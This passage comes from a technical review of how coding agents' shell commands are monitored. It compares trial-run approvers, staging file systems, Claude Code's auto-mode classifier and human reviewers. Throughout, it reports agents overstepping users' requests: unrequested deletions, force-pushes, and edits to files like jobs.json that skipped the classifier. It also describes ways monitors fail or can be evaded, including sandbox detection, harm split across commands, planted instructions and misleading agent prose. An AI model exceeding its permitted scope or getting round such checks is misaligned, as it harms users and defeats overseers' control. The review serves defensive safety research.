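| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

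Caper cut the rate of harmful outcomes on SABER to about a third of the rate with no approval step. The fairest comparison with auto mode uses the version of Caper that ran inside Claude Code, because only the approval step differed. In that comparison, the rate of harmful outcomes was 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper.

When Caper prevented harm, the task was sometimes left unfinished. The agent declined the task or stopped to ask the user in 19.1% of runs, up from 9.1% without approval. The share of runs that did no harm but ended in neither success nor a safe refusal rose from about 14% to about 25%. Caper blocked 23.7% of the commands, and at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. SABER has no harmless versions of its tasks, so these figures can't show how many blocks were mistakes.

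SABER's scoring had some of the faults of a text-based monitor because it inferred certain effects from the text of commands. Wu and colleagues audited its verdicts and found that it had counted a search for the letters "scp" as running the file-copying program of that name, and writing a script as running it. They corrected these errors for every system, which lowered Caper's harmful rate from 9.0% to 6.7%. The audit covered their own runs, so it could have favoured Caper, but Caper also had the lowest rate under the original scoring, where the other six systems ranged from 16.0% to 23.4%.

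### Hidden harm and safe twins

Wu and colleagues designed the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, to measure false alarms as well. They took 13 small projects from the YoloFS test suite. In each, the user asks the agent to run a particular tool for an ordinary job, such as deploying the project. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. The researchers packaged the tool as a readable script, a Makefile that calls a script, a longer chain of scripts, or a compiled program with its source code removed, which produced 102 dangerous tasks.

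Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code does no harm. Blocking the tool in a twin is therefore always a false alarm. A program scored the outcomes by checking the final files, so the scores didn't depend on a language model's judgment of what counted as harm.

Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked the tool in only one of the 102 twins. Among the other approvers, those that blocked the tool more often in dangerous tasks also blocked it more often in the twins, because they could not distinguish the two. One guardrail model, TS-Guard, blocked 38.9% of all commands but stopped the harmful one in only 8.8% of dangerous tasks. More tasks ended in harm with TS-Guard than with no approval at all, possibly because it kept the agent from inspecting tools before running them.

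One false alarm in 102 is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 5.3%, or 200 to 5,300 false blocks per 100,000 harmless commands. The rate could also be different in ordinary work, because the twins are not a sample of it.

### Predicting effects or observing them

A simpler method would be to ask a language model to predict what a command will do. Wu and colleagues tested this by having the approver's own model read the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep, and predict the command's effects. The approver then received this prediction instead of an effects report.

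| What the approver received | Harmful outcomes | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command and conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, with observed effects but no file diffs | 13.7% | 2.9% |

Prediction reduced harm at least as well as observation. The gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks out of 102, so it could easily be chance. But with predictions, the approver still blocked 63 of the 102 twins. Wu and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty. The approver blocked every twin in which the tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read. It also blocked 46.2% of the twins in which the tool was a readable script, so missing code can't be the whole explanation. In a separate check, the same model received each tool's full code and the complete file changes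 from a run, and it judged every twin safe.

Without the diffs, the number of overwriting tasks that ended in harm rose from three to ten, while the number of deletion tasks that ended in harm barely changed. A deletion is obvious from a list of files, but an overwritten file appears only as one whose size has changed.

Adding the conversation didn't help on this benchmark. When the approver received just the command and the observed effects, 1.0% of dangerous tasks ended in harm and it blocked no twins. The conversation may have given the approver reasons to excuse a suspicious change. But no user in YoloFS-Ext asks the agent to destroy the file, so an approver can do well there without knowing what the user wanted. In real work, a user may well ask an agent to delete source files.

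### Staging changes for later review

YoloFS also shows what a command did, but leaves the decision to the agent and the user. Zhong, Liao and colleagues built it as an extra layer over the computer's normal file system (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). The agent's changes go into a separate store, and commands run as if the changes were real. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier snapshot, but it can't commit changes to the real files. At the end of the session, the user reviews the net changes and either commits or discards them.

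Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS checks access before it happens. If a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, the file system pauses the command and prompts the user about that path.

Zhong and colleagues tried YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks with hidden damage. In eight, the agent noticed and reversed the damage without special prompting. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. After one deployment script deleted the source folder, for example, the agent noticed the deletion but considered it normal. The real files were intact in all 11 cases because the user had not committed the changes.

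In Wu and colleagues' larger test, the agent reversed changes in 66 of 102 dangerous tasks, and three of those still ended in harm. Of the 36 in which it reversed nothing, 33 ended in harm. Wu and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent should judge the effects before the changes take hold.

Their comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS. They scored the staged files as the user would receive them, so they counted damage that a careful user might have rejected. They also reproduced only the summaries and undo commands, not the permission prompts for sensitive files, which could have prevented some of the credential leaks on SABER. The quality of the judge may matter as much as the timing. When Wu and colleagues gave Caper a weaker approver, 33.3% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, close to the 35.3% for YoloFS.

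Staging adds little overhead, however. Reads and writes to staged files ran within about 2% of normal speed in Zhong and colleagues' tests, and no model has to approve each command.

### Whether idiom still matters

A monitor that judges commands by their effects should be less sensitive to how an agent writes them. After Caper removes routine events, its reports on the `sed` line and the Python script from the earlier table should be nearly identical. An agent could therefore switch from one to the other without setting off more alarms.

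Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument about permission rules. In their tests, Codex wrapped a simple `sed` edit in a multi-line command with error handling, and its longest command was 330 characters. When a user chose "don't ask again", Codex suggested a rule that was either broad enough to allow any `sed` edit or so narrow that it would never apply again. A YoloFS rule covers a path, so it applies whichever command the agent uses.

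Wu and colleagues also found that the way a command is written can strongly affect a verdict based on its text. When the approver received only the command, it blocked all 26 harmless tools run as `./run.sh` and all 24 run as `./tool`, but only 3 of the 52 run as `make go`, although the tools did the same kinds of work. When it also received the effects report, it blocked none of them. However, the wording in these tests came from the user's request, not from the agent's habits.

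Sistla and colleagues come closest to testing this directly. Their monitor, Tether, builds on the file isolation that Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*. It translates a command's system calls into 11 basic actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and applies fixed rules to them instead of asking a model. To check the translation, the researchers generated sequences of file operations and carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, such as a standard utility, a chain of pipes or a direct request to the operating system. Tether was supposed to reach the same decision whichever method they used. Through these tests and trials in which an agent tried to evade the monitor, the researchers found and fixed several faults, including a failure to track hard links (second names for the same file).

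Sistla and colleagues don't give the number of sequences or the rate of disagreement, and they chose the methods to cover the operating system, not to imitate agents. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues compared verdicts on the same work done with commands people typically write and with commands typical of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so the expected advantage is well reasoned but hasn't been measured.

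It is also unlikely to be complete. Caper's approver still reads the original command, so an odd style could influence its decision. Some idioms have different effects even when they give the same answer. A recursive search opens every file in a folder, including secret ones, while a targeted search opens only a few. Tether wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions, 17 of them because of such broad reads. An agent that came to use recursive searches more often would probably be wrongly blocked more often.

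### What a trial run can't settle

A snapshot can't reverse anything that happens on another machine. In the incident where an agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, a trial run with network access would have deleted them before anyone judged the result. Caper avoids this by cutting off the network, but that also blocks legitimate deployments and downloads. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing access to trusted package registries, because whatever they return stays in the container and disappears if Caper rolls the command back.

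Tether instead sends network traffic through a local proxy, which holds each request until the rules have checked everything the command has done so far. However, it can inspect encrypted web traffic only when the destination is simulated, and most real web traffic is encrypted. *ShellVis* (2026) describes a tool for testing shell scripts and proposes a third approach for effects the tool can't simulate. The tool would stop before the effect, show it to the user and let the user type in the expected response so the script could continue. This would suit a person developing a script better than an agent running hundreds of commands unattended.

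Caper's rollback restores only files, so running programs are a problem even inside the container. A test server that an earlier command had started would presumably stop when Caper replaced the container. Tether pauses any background programs still running when the command ends, but its tracing ends then too, so it can't follow what they do afterwards.

A trial run can miss effects that come later. If a command adds a script that runs at the next commit or restart, the trial run records the new file but not what the script will do. Caper's approver is told to look for delayed effects like this. If the agent triggers the script itself, Caper traces that run as well, but it can't trace a run on a colleague's laptop or a production server. A program may also behave differently on another date or outside a container, and an attacker could write one that does nothing harmful when it detects a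 sandbox. An attacker could also spread the harm over several commands that each look harmless, or plant misleading text where it will end up in the report. Neither of Wu and colleagues' benchmarks includes an attacker who adapts to Caper.

Even a complete record of a command's effects needs interpretation. Hu and colleagues point out that resetting a database is routine during development but catastrophic in production. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a database migration also dropped three tables, and the approver blocked it because the file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The file shrank only because the command had also compacted it. Many databases keep the space from dropped tables, so without compaction the size might not have changed.

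A permitted change can also be harmful because of its content, such as a security flaw in code the agent was asked to edit. Tether stopped all 344 attacks that its rules could describe, but Sistla and colleagues excluded attacks of this kind, which they say no formal monitor can catch without blocking useful work. By their count, a language model needs to examine the content in 28.2% of sessions in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other.

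Trial runs also take time. Caper's sandbox added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. Its approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about the same as without an effects report. For 100,000 allowed commands a day, the sandbox would add about 14 hours of waiting across all agents, and the approver about 89 hours. The test commands had a median running time of only 81 milliseconds. Tracing could slow long builds much more, and Sistla and colleagues report that `strace` noticeably slowed their experiments.

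A team could save most of this time by using trial runs selectively. Running a command under observation adds little if normalization reduces it to a plain read of one ordinary project file. Builds, project scripts and inline programs are better candidates, because their text reveals the least about what they will do.

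## Using a language model to judge commands

A language model can often tell what a command would do from its text, without a trial run or a full parser. CARE and Caper use a model for part of their decisions. Claude Code's auto mode, the best documented product of this kind, uses one for every shell command that its fixed rules don't settle.

### Reading an unfamiliar command

Anthropic's configuration guide gives a harmless example of a rule that depends on a command being written in the usual way. A user can ask for a prompt before any command that begins with `git push`. But Git also accepts options between those two words, such as one that names a different folder. Anthropic warns that a push written that way doesn't match the rule, so no prompt appears.

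*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) tested whether a pattern-based command checker still worked after rewriting that left the meaning unchanged. The test used 64 cases, five of them controls. The success rate was 52% or 77%, depending on how the results are counted. The checker caught none of the cases that split one kind of dangerous action across several commands.

A language model can judge a command using what it has learned about programming instead of a fixed pattern. For example, if it has learned that Python's `open` is read-only by default, it can give an inline script that reads lines 40 to 60 of a file the same verdict as the equivalent `sed` command, even though nobody wrote a rule for either. If an agent gradually shifts from `sed` to Python, the monitor should need less retuning than a list of patterns would.

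However, the model's reading is a prediction, and the names and style of a command can influence it along with the meaning.

### Which actions skip the classifier

Anthropic describes three tiers of actions in auto mode, and only the third goes to the classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run immediately, as do commands that match a user's narrow permission rules. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because checking each one would slow routine coding and the user can review them later through version control. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

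An agent's choice of tool can therefore decide whether the classifier reviews an action at all:

| What the agent does | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Edits a project file with the built-in editing tool | Runs without review |
| Makes the same edit with an inline Python script | Goes to the classifier |
| Runs `npm test`, which the user has explicitly allowed | Runs without review |

If a new model version started writing files through the shell instead of the editing tool, the classifier would review more of its work. If the new version used the editing tool more instead, the classifier would review less, and the number of alarms might fall for that reason alone.

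Even a narrow permission rule that allows a command by its opening words may also let through a destructive argument that nobody anticipated. Claude Code has a setting that suspends all such rules for shell commands in auto mode, though this adds a delay to each command.

### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, including any description attached to a call, so that it can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. The prose might include, for example, a mistaken or deceptive claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier.

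Claude Code also removes tool output from the classifier's input, because an attacker's instructions usually enter a session through it. Suppose a file contains instructions to post the project's passwords to a website. The classifier never receives the file, but it does receive the agent's command to post the passwords, and it can block that command because the user didn't ask for it. A separate probe scans tool output for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

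Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of input. It did worse on real cases of agents overstepping when it received the agent's messages and tool output as well. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only the tool calls, but then it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

With the output removed, if the agent cancels a job called `abc123`, the classifier can't tell whether the agent took that name from a list of the user's jobs or made it up. The agent also can't explain an odd command in its prose, though comments inside a script remain because they are part of the tool call. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (2026) found that removing comments and docstrings didn't reduce what two other monitors caught on one set of runs, but on another set the smaller monitor had relied partly on comments.

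### Judging impact instead of surface text

Under its instructions, the classifier should judge an action by its real-world impact. If an agent writes a script to a file and then runs it, the classifier should judge the contents of the script, not the short command that starts it. It should treat several commands joined by `&&` as a single action. If a Python script assembles a shell command from pieces, the classifier should work out the finished command before deciding.

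This resembles normalization, but the model does the rewriting internally and can use earlier steps in the session. A parser that receives one command at a time has no record of what the agent wrote to a file two minutes earlier.

The method works only if the relevant text is in the session. Claude Code removes the output of file reads, so the classifier can see a script's contents only if the agent wrote the script. The classifier also can't read a compiled program. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a user asked an agent to run a compiled deployment tool, and auto mode allowed it. The tool also overwrote a source file, which could not be predicted from the command. Caper observed the change in a trial run and blocked the command.

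### The fast stage and the reasoning stage

The model judges each action in up to two stages. In the fast stage, it answers yes or no with a single token, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same input again, this time with a final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the fast stage and skip the slower one. Because the input is the same, the software can also save computation by reusing nearly all the processing from the fast stage.

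In March 2026, Anthropic published results from three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its own employees. The second was 52 overeager actions from real sessions, each of which an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic data leaks, many of which used obfuscation.

| Test set | Measure | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
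| 10,000 real tool calls | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage releases about 95% of the harmless calls that the fast stage flags. But it can't flag actions that the fast stage let through, so it can raise the miss rate but not lower it. The classifier missed about nine actions in the overeager set, including about five that the fast stage had flagged and the reasoning stage then released.

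The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The miss rate in real use could also be higher than 17%, because the set includes only dangerous actions that someone noticed. The false-positive rate comes from a much larger sample, but all of it is from one company, whose employees may work differently from other users. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls include any that would normally skip the classifier. If they do, the false-positive rate among the calls it normally reviews is higher.

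The lower miss rate for data leaks suggests that obfuscation alone doesn't usually defeat the classifier, but a command's style could still matter. Anthropic doesn't give separate rates for plain and obfuscated leaks, and the classifier may miss fewer leaks because sending secrets to an outsider is a clearer violation than most overeager actions.

### Errors about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites the history of a shared branch), but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) doesn't authorize a force-push, and approval of one action doesn't cover a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every version it tested did more harm than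 good.

This limits how much the classifier could improve by understanding commands better. Rewriting a force-push in the plainest possible form would not show whether the user wanted one.

Other model judges have similar trouble. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared language models' verdicts on 200 cases from coding agents with the majority label from three annotators per case. The models agreed strongly with people about which files an agent had read and whether it had left its environment intact. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking many actions through a long log. Auto mode's classifier judges one action at a time, but it too has to connect an action with something the user wrote much earlier.

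### A stress test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests designed to make consent hard to judge. They wrote 128 prompts for four tasks: deleting old Git branches, cancelling cluster jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts ranged from explicit ("Cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a") to vague ("my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention"). They also varied in how many targets they covered and whether they concerned a low-risk or a production system.

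For each prompt, fixed rules determined which targets the agent was allowed to change. Other targets with very similar names were off limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks in isolated containers with simulated tools, and the researchers examined each of the 253 actions that changed something. An action counted as unsafe if it affected a target the agent was not allowed to change.

| Actions | Unsafe actions let through | Safe actions blocked |
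|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The agent made the file edits because the simulated systems kept their records in project files such as `jobs.json`. When it couldn't find the program it expected, it often changed these records directly. As an example, Ji and colleagues compare two ways of removing the same off-limits job. The classifier blocked the cancellation command but never received the equivalent edit to `jobs.json`. The researchers don't regard the edit as deliberate evasion, since the agent was using the tool it had.

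On a real cluster, deleting a line from a local list of jobs usually wouldn't cancel any job. The gap is more serious where project files control live systems, as in many automated deployments and data pipelines. Even excluding the file edits, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it reviewed.

The agent could list the jobs and their owners, but Claude Code removed that output from what the classifier received. This was part of the difficulty, because the classifier could only compare the user's request with the job name the agent had chosen, and two names might differ by a single letter.

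The classifier was more cautious on production systems than on low-risk ones. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The miss rate was also lower for requests that covered several targets than for those that named one. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier treats batch operations as risky instead of checking each target, but they caution that the mix of tasks explains part of the difference. For job cancellations alone, the miss rate showed no steady trend.

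The 81% and Anthropic's 17% don't contradict each other. Anthropic collected oversteps that occurred during its employees' work, while Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side in every task. More than half of the actions in their test were unsafe, far more than would be normal in everyday work. They also counted file edits that the product exempts by design. The 81% shows that the classifier can fail badly when a request leaves the target unclear, but it can't be used to estimate how often a typical user would be harmed.

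The labels are reasonably reliable. Another model, Claude Opus, judged the actions, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed on 44. But the agent attempted each prompt only once, and four synthetic jobs are a narrow sample. The share of tasks completed safely rose only from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8% with auto mode.

### Changes since April

The stress test describes auto mode as it was in April 2026. Anthropic's current documentation lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the default classifier instead of Sonnet 4.6, and many sessions now send actions to Anthropic's servers for review. Terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

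Several changes give the classifier facts that the command's text lacks. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` and tells the classifier whether any exists. Anthropic also added a check for whether a push would go to a public, private or trusted repository, since the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. Developers can attach notes to a tool's result for the classifier to read. A company could use these to tell the classifier who owns a cluster job, but including text from an untrusted source would bring back the risk that removing tool output was meant to avoid.

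A user's consent clears a block only if it names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch to force-push. "You can force-push" is not enough. Certain blocks, including the one on sending secrets outside, remain in place whatever the user approves in the conversation.

Edits to ordinary project files still skip the classifier, but edits to protected files now go to it. The protected files include Git's internal files, shell startup scripts and most of Claude Code's own settings. The classifier also checks for some dangerous edits later, when the agent commits or pushes them. For instance, it can block a change that would make an automated build send a password somewhere new. Neither measure would catch an edit to a file like `jobs.json` that takes effect immediately.

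Under one new rule, the classifier blocks an agent from deleting a folder if the folder's path is in a variable whose value doesn't appear in the session. This will block some harmless deletions only because of how they are written, but the agent can easily try again with the full path written out, which produces a command that a person can check.

Anthropic has since reported better results on other tests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a comparison with 1,053 human testers, and its miss rate on Apollo Research's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after one round of changes. Neither test used Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, so these results don't show whether that weakness has improved.

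### The same action in different styles

A researcher can test whether a model judges meaning or style by writing the same action in several ways and comparing the verdicts. The closest published test is in Liu and colleagues' study of CARE. They disguised 50 dangerous commands with each of five techniques, which gave 250 commands. A language model given only the command text caught about 98% of them, while a simple set of text patterns caught 39%.

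The model also flagged 25.2% of the ordinary harmless commands in the same test. It may have flagged the disguised commands because of what they did or because they looked strange. The test included no harmless commands written in equally strange ways, so its results can't separate these explanations.

In the study's main test, Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, caught 39.6% of the dangerous commands, most of which were undisguised. Its reported scores imply that it caught about 88% of the disguised set. The text patterns also did better on the disguised set than in the main test, where they caught 17.3%. The 50 original commands were probably more blatant than those in the main test, which would explain at least part of both increases. Disguise may also have made Llama Guard 3 more likely to flag commands, but that wouldn't explain the text patterns' improvement, because they can't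 respond to style in general.

False alarms from a model judge can add up over a session. When Liu and colleagues tested an agent on harmless tasks, CARE blocked only four commands. The same text-only judge blocked 176, and the share of tasks completed fell from 65.3% to 57.7%. Auto mode's classifier should do better on such tasks because it also receives the user's request.

Wu and colleagues' approver, which treated `./run.sh` and `make go` so differently, is more direct evidence that wording can change a verdict. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes experiments in which renaming parts of a program, without changing what it did, sometimes changed a model's conclusions about the code. An agent that gives its variables meaningless names could therefore get a different verdict from one that names them clearly, and misleading names could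 distort the verdict more than meaningless ones.

No such test of auto mode appears to have been published. A team could measure how command style affects false alarms by taking harmless commands from an agent's logs, rewriting each the way a person would type it, and running both versions to confirm that they do the same thing. The judge would then review both versions with the same user request and session history.

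The test needs a large sample if it counts only final blocks. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, 1,000 commands would produce about four blocks. A style that doubled the rate would produce about eight, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Counting the fast stage's flags would give a clearer result. At a rate of 8.5%, it would flag about 85 of the 1,000 commands, and a doubling to 170 would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Counting these flags for every new version of the agent could also reveal drift before users notice more blocked commands.

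## What human reviewers catch and what to show them

When automated checks can't determine whether a command is safe, the usual fallback is to ask a person. Claude Code does this after repeated denials, and ShellPlan and YoloFS also leave some decisions to the user. This works only if people notice the harmful commands among the harmless ones, and in one large controlled test most people didn't.

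### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic ran that test before making auto mode the default in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

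The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted the cases in which only one of the two caught the command, and the other cells of this table follow from the totals:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

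The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too. If a person had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue may explain the drop, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quick to approve from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose where in a session to put the dangerous command.

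The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer connected to a production database. Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the manual approvals that the product was about to replace. It published no figures for harmless prompts, so we can't tell how many of those the testers or the classifier would have refused. The commands were clearly dangerous, unlike the ambiguous requests in Ji and colleagues' stress test.

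Data from real sessions supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

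Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, agreed on his blog that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't keep them safe, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on planted instructions.

### A game with many threats

People did much better in a browser game that gives the player 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* introduced the game, and scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player missed about a third of the threats.

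Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as erasing the whole disk, but 35.0% of those that went beyond the task to read things like stored credentials. They did worst when the harm was hidden behind a familiar script name. `npm run` followed by a script name runs whatever the project's configuration file defines under that name. Players approved the three harmful commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other exfiltration-style attacks. The suspicious script was visible in the agent's history just above the prompt, but many players either didn't read it or didn't connect it with the command.

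Players also blocked many harmless commands. They rejected 45% of requests to clear old build output and 59% of requests to set an internal package source. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

About 34% of the game's commands were threats, far more than in ordinary work. The players had chosen to take part and were racing a clock. Unlike Anthropic's testers, they also knew they were looking for threats.

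Two smaller experiments also had a high share of harmful actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people without software backgrounds supervising a simulated assistant. One group of 34 had to approve every action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) included one group of 20 volunteers who received ordinary approval prompts for actions such as sending files.

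| Study | Harmful or unrequested share of prompts | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Browser game | About 34% | About 66% |
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompts | 50% | 45.0% |

The studies differ too much for the table to isolate the effect of rarity. Still, the lowest figure by far comes from the only study in which harm was rare, and harm is probably even rarer in real work.

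### Why people approve harmful commands

People may approve a harmful command because they get too many prompts, can't read the command, or can read it but can't tell what it will do. Zhong and colleagues found examples of all three among 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, and six reports involved both problems. People tend to report dramatic failures, so these counts don't show how often each problem occurs in normal use.

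Even people who mean to be careful can become less so after many permission prompts. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped after many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

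Reviewers of finished code show a similar pattern. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last, while their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the rise, but the data don't measure its quality directly.

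Sending more commands to a person can therefore make review less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) bases this argument on a model of a tiring reviewer, not an experiment on people. Anthropic's rates give a rough idea of the possible effect. Suppose one monitor refers only a few commands, including eight of the day's ten harmful ones, and another refers nearly everything, including all ten. If the first monitor's reviewer catches 17% of the harmful commands referred to them and the second's catches 5%, the first reviewer stops about 1.4 harmful commands a day on average and the second stops 0.5.

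Only the second cause, a command that people can't read, comes directly from unusual idiom. One of Zhong and colleagues' examples is a Codex prompt like those described earlier, in which error handling surrounds a one-word edit. In a forum request titled *Add “Explain” to shell command approval*, a Cursor user asked for a button to explain each part of a command, to avoid "approving opaque one-liners". If an agent's commands become more deeply nested or its variable names less meaningful, more prompts will have this problem.

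Zhong and colleagues don't count unreadable commands separately. Their 31 reports of uninformative prompts also include short commands with hidden effects, so unreadable text contributed to at most 31 of the 290 reports. One of the short commands was `python3 setup.py`, which anyone who uses Python can read, but approving it means approving whatever is in the script.

The effect of a command can also depend on what the agent did earlier. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Planted instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name in the request all look fine.

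Careful code review doesn't solve this problem, because some effects never appear in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who inspected diffs approved several risky types of action more carefully, perhaps because they were used to having something concrete to check, though the survey can't establish the cause.

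Making commands easier to read would leave much of the problem unsolved. All of Yan's participants received plain-language descriptions, and those who had to approve every action still approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they found it helpful. But 12 of 34 let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

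Unusual idioms can also lead to more prompts if they set off false alarms that go to a person. Even a team that reads its agent's commands easily may have this problem if its rules send too many of them for review.

### A review screen for one command

An ordinary permission prompt in Claude Code displays what the agent is about to do, followed by the user's options. A more useful screen would add the information a reviewer needs to judge the action. Suppose a user asks an agent to "raise the request timeout to 60 seconds", and the agent proposes this harmless-looking edit:

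`bash -c 'f=settings.py; test -f "$f" && sed -i "s/TIMEOUT = 30/TIMEOUT = 60/" "$f"; grep -n TIMEOUT "$f"'`

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Original text | The full command, exactly as it will run |
| Standard form | Edits `settings.py`, replacing `TIMEOUT = 30` with `TIMEOUT = 60` on every matching line; then prints lines containing `TIMEOUT` |
| Observed effects | `REQUEST_TIMEOUT` changed from 30 to 60; `DB_TIMEOUT` changed from 30 to 60; no other file changed; no network attempts |
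| Relation to the task | The user asked to "raise the request timeout to 60 seconds"; the request does not mention the database timeout |
| Still unknown | Whether a running server would load the new values, because no server was running during the trial |

Normalization produces the standard form, which makes the command easier to read. But a reviewer who understands every word could still miss the mistake, because the command doesn't name the second setting. That name appears only in the observed effects, which come from a trial run. If a trial run isn't safe, the observed effects row should read "not observed" rather than "no effects".

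Hossain and colleagues tested most of these ideas on approval screens for email, shared documents and purchasing. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each screen, made 12 decisions apiece, half of them about harmful actions:

| What the screen contained | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
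| The same, with the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

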